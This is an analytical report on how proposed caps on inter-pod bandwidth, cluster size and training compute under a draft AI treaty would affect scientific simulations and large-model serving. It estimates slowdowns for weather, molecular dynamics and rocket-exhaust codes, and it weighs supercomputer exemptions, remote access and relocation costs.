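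Molecular dynamics programs simulate the movement of individual atoms. Each chip handles one region and, at every step, needs the positions of atoms just outside it. At its fastest, the program GROMACS completes a step in 100 to 200 microseconds (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025, *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange*), so its chips exchange data thousands of times a second.

### What a cap on links would do

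Slow links already affect existing codes. *legoESM* (2026), a paper on another climate model, reports that one of the model's grid exchanges "anti-scales" on an ordinary network, meaning that the exchange gets slower as servers are added.

A pod of 72 chips would send an estimated 1.6 GB/s across its boundary during a ten-day forecast with SD3, and about 6 GB/s during a simulation of the exhaust from about 1,500 rocket engines. *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes the exhaust simulation, which ran for seven hours on about 9,200 Nvidia chips. Both estimates assume borders three cells deep and five four-byte values per cell. They also assume that the chips keep computing while data moves, so each step takes as long as whichever is slower, computing or moving data.

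| Limit on each pod | Ten-day global forecast | Rocket exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 minutes | 7 hours |
| 25 Gbit/s | Little change | 13 hours |
| 125 MB/s | 15 hours | 2 weeks |
| 1 MB/s | 11 weeks | 5 years |

The estimates leave out global sums and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the gap between the last two rows is much larger. At 125 MB/s, the looser cap proposed by Lucid Computing, a national weather service could still produce a forecast, though it would be poorly suited to urgent warnings. At 1 MB/s, the forecast would finish long after the period it was meant to predict.

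A cap high enough for these simulations would do little to slow a violator, because low-communication training of a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 needs about 13 MB/s per pod, less than a hundredth of what the forecast needs.

Dispersal would slow some scientific computing even if fast fibre joined the sites. Light takes about 150 microseconds to travel 30 kilometres through fibre, as long as a GROMACS step. Over 1,000 kilometres, the 120 sea-ice exchanges would add 0.6 seconds to a step that now takes less than 0.1 seconds. Either delay would have little effect on training with ten-second steps.

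### What a limit on cluster size would catch

Much scientific work would fit in a pod. Doijade and colleagues found that GROMACS reaches its top speed at about 20,000 atoms per GPU, so 72 GPUs are enough for 1.4 million atoms. Biologists commonly simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of atoms, and often run many copies that need no links between them.

Simulations of larger molecular systems would run more slowly. For a system of 23 million atoms, 1,152 GPUs simulated 716 nanoseconds a day. A rack of 72 newer chips would probably simulate about 250, judging by a test with a similar number of atoms per chip.

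The table covers published runs and includes three more codes. *MIRGE* (2025) simulates a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in supersonic air. *Scaling SU(2) to 1000 GPUs using HiRep* (2024) reports lattice calculations, and *Exascale Implicit Kinetic Plasma Simulations on El Capitan* (2025) simulates the plasma around Earth.

| Calculation | Accelerators used | Under a limit of 72 | Under a limit of 1,000 |
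|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean model | 4 to 64 | Runs | Runs |
| Global weather, 12 km cells | 48 to 384 | Runs more slowly | Runs |
| Scramjet | 16 to 512, with good scaling to 256 | Runs more slowly | Runs |
| Lattice physics | Up to about 1,000, less efficient above 128 for a fixed problem | Runs more slowly | Runs |
| Molecular dynamics, 23 million atoms | Up to 1,152 | About a third of the speed | Nearly full speed |
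| Whole Earth system, 1.25 km cells | 2,048 to 20,480 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Global weather, 1.5 km cells | 3,072 to 24,576 | Far too slow, if it fits | Too slow for most uses |
| Rocket exhaust | 9,200 to 37,800 | Only much smaller versions | Only smaller versions |
| Plasma around Earth | Up to 32,768 | Only much smaller versions | Only smaller versions |

A few fields that simulate the whole planet or very large flows would therefore lose the most. Climate researchers want kilometre-sized cells because models with coarser cells cannot represent individual thunderstorms and have to approximate them statistically. Klocke and colleagues could not fit their model on fewer than 2,048 chips because it tracks nearly a trillion values.

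### Why one large model needs many chips

A mixture-of-experts model such as V3 uses only some of its weights for each token, but the chips must keep all of them in memory. Thirteen H100s with 80 GB of memory each could hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but they would have little room left for the conversations they serve.

For each conversation, the chips also store the context, a set of intermediate results for every token so far, which the model rereads to write the next token. DeepSeek's engineers put this at about 70 KB per token for V3, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 0.7 GB. With many users at once, some user needs almost every expert at each step. A full chip therefore has to read nearly its whole memory to write one more token for each user. At 3,350 GB/s, that takes 24 milliseconds, which gives each user about 42 tokens a second. The number of users depends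 on the space left after the weights:

output per chip = (M − W / n) / (c × t)

Here M is the memory of one chip, W the size of the weights, n the number of chips sharing the model, c the size of one conversation's context and t the time to read a chip's memory once.

| H100s sharing the model | Weights per chip | Space for contexts | Tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62.5 GB | 17.5 GB | 1,050 |
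| 32 | 31 GB | 49 GB | 2,900 |
| 72 | 14 GB | 66 GB | 4,000 |
| 144 | 7 GB | 73 GB | 4,400 |

Sixteen chips can run the model, but each produces about a quarter as much as it would in a group of 144. In a group of 72, each produces about 10% less than it would in a group of 144.

These figures are too high because they leave out computing time and traffic between chips. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that it generated answers with V3 and R1 on groups of 144 H800s. Each eight-chip server generated about 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip. In May 2025, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, reported about 2,800 tokens a second per chip on 96 H100s. These results suggest that the smallest pod of H100s that serves a trillion-weight model well has between 72 and 100 chips. Nvidia's GB300 has 288 GB of memory, so 16 to 32 of those would probably be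 enough.

Fast links have to reach every chip in such a group. V3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers and sends them to eight experts in each of 58 layers. With the number formats DeepSeek used in training, each token generates about 10 MB of traffic between chips. At 1,850 tokens a second, a chip sends about 18 GB/s. A bandwidth cap at the edge of each eight-chip server would prevent the model from running this way.

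### Reading prompts and writing answers

DeepSeek uses separate chips to read prompts and to write answers. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so reading depends mostly on arithmetic speed. It writes an answer one token at a time, so writing depends mostly on memory speed. If the same chips did both, a long prompt could hold up other users' answers. DeepSeek reads prompts on groups of 32 chips and then sends the stored context to another group that writes the answer.

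For a 2,000-token prompt, this transfer moves about 140 MB of stored context, compared with about 8 KB for the text. It would take just over a second on a 125 MB/s link and more than two minutes at 1 MB/s. In SGLang's test, each server processed 52,300 input tokens a second, which produces about 3.7 GB/s of context. The operator would therefore have to put both groups in the same pod or give up the split and lose some efficiency. DeepSeek's two groups total 176 chips. MIRI's traffic test did not include stored contexts.

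Operators also save contexts to reuse when a user continues a conversation. DeepSeek reported that 342 billion of the 608 billion prompt tokens it received in one day came from stored contexts. Without them, its chips would have processed 2.3 times as many prompt tokens. A capped pod could store its users' contexts on local disks, but could reuse them only if those users returned to the same pod. Lucid's plan to route requests to pods at random would prevent this.

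### How much a serving pod can train

Training needs about eight bytes of memory per weight, by Lucid's rule, while running a model needs one or two. A pod that serves a trillion-weight model can therefore train a model with at least 100 billion weights using only its internal links. Computing power limits the pod's training more than memory does. At the usual 40% efficiency, one H100 performs 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

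| Pod | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to match Covenant-72B | Time to match V3's main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | 32 | 4 × 10^23 | 15 months | 9 years |
| 72 H100s | 72 | 9 × 10^23 | 7 months | 4 years |
| 32 GB300s | 80 | 1 × 10^24 | 6 months | 4 years |
| 176 H100s | 176 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3 months | 20 months |
| 72 GB300s | 180 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3 months | 20 months |

The 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty is almost exactly the amount of computation 80 H100-equivalents can do in a year. A pod of that size is just large enough to serve a trillion-parameter model well. A full rack of 72 GB300s could do more than twice as much computation, so owners might have to split their racks. Inspectors would also have to notice if a pod trained for two years, and a state with 1,000 pods could train 1,000 such models at once.

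Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the conflict mostly disappears, because no pod in the table could perform more than about 0.2% of the cap in a year.

Different chips could ease the conflict under the lower cap. A pod of 72 H20s, which have fast memory but slow arithmetic, could generate answers about as fast as 72 H100s while performing only about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP a year. It would process prompts more slowly, and owners would have to replace their existing chips.

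### Exemptions for scientific machines

An agreement could let vetted supercomputers keep their full-speed links, and few machines would need this exemption. The table uses the chip makers' ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, and its El Capitan row counts only the processors used in the largest plasma run.

| Machine | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
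| El Capitan, United States | At least 32,768 | 32,000 | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | 23,500 | 30 hours | 3.4 years |
| Frontier, United States | 39,424 | 15,000 | 2 days | 5 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 10,750 | 3 days | 7 years |

Together, these machines have about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate. Exempting them would weaken a cap on frontier-scale runs only slightly, provided the exemption covered a fixed list of machines and barred owners from adding chips. But a government that seized any one of them could finish a run above the draft treaty's ceiling within three days.

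Limiting the exemption to short periods would not solve this. Klocke and colleagues plan to simulate 13 months of the Earth system on JUPITER. At their fastest measured speed, that would take 2.7 days on 20,480 chips. In the same time, those chips could perform almost 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

An exemption could instead cover new chips that are fast only at the arithmetic science needs. Aarts and colleagues need reliable 64-bit arithmetic and worry that chip makers increasingly favour lower precision. Most of the other codes rely mostly on 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs 16-bit operations about 15 times as fast as 32-bit ones, so a chip that was no faster with shorter numbers would train models about 15 times more slowly. A machine the size of Alps built from such chips would need about 40 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The chips' owners could not easily reverse the restriction, but chip makers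 would have to design the chips for a small market.

### Higher caps and remote access

Negotiators could allow a scientific site 6 GB/s per pod and inspect it more closely. Ordinary training of a V3-sized model would still run more than 20 times slower than normal, but low-communication training would fit easily within the cap. Inspectors could catch such training while they were on site. Once they left, the cap would hinder it only by requiring the extra computation needed to train on separate groups of chips.

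Wiring each pod only to its neighbours would not hinder training much either. Aarts and colleagues favour such layouts for lattice physics, but training can use them too, because chips can average gradients by passing partial sums from neighbour to neighbour around a ring.

Remote access to a consolidated site disrupts scientists' work the least, since many already send their jobs to distant supercomputers. But their results can be very large. Klocke and colleagues' model produces about 17.5 TB each time it saves its complete state. Downloading that would take 39 hours at 125 MB/s and almost seven months at 1 MB/s, so scientists would have to analyse most results at the site. A host country that broke the rules would gain more from this remedy than from a higher cap, because it would have a complete cluster with working links.

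### The cost of moving chips

Few published figures exist for the cost of relocating or dispersing chips, but the cost of idle equipment gives a lower bound. At the mid-2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 H100s cost $3.1 billion, or $1.7 million a day over a five-year life. Moving them to a prepared hall takes about 28 days, which would waste $48 million. Leaving them idle for the 122 days that xAI needed to convert a factory would waste about $210 million. Neither figure includes new buildings or lost sales.

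Inference companies would lose little from dispersal after the move. A site with 5,000 chips can hold 69 pods of 72 chips, and each pod works independently. Climate scientists would lose more, but they could still use one of these sites if it kept its full internal links. The ICON climate model simulated 33 days per day of computing on 2,048 chips and 92 on 8,192, so it might simulate about 65 on 5,000. A 30-year simulation would then take about five and a half months, compared with two and a half on most of JUPITER.
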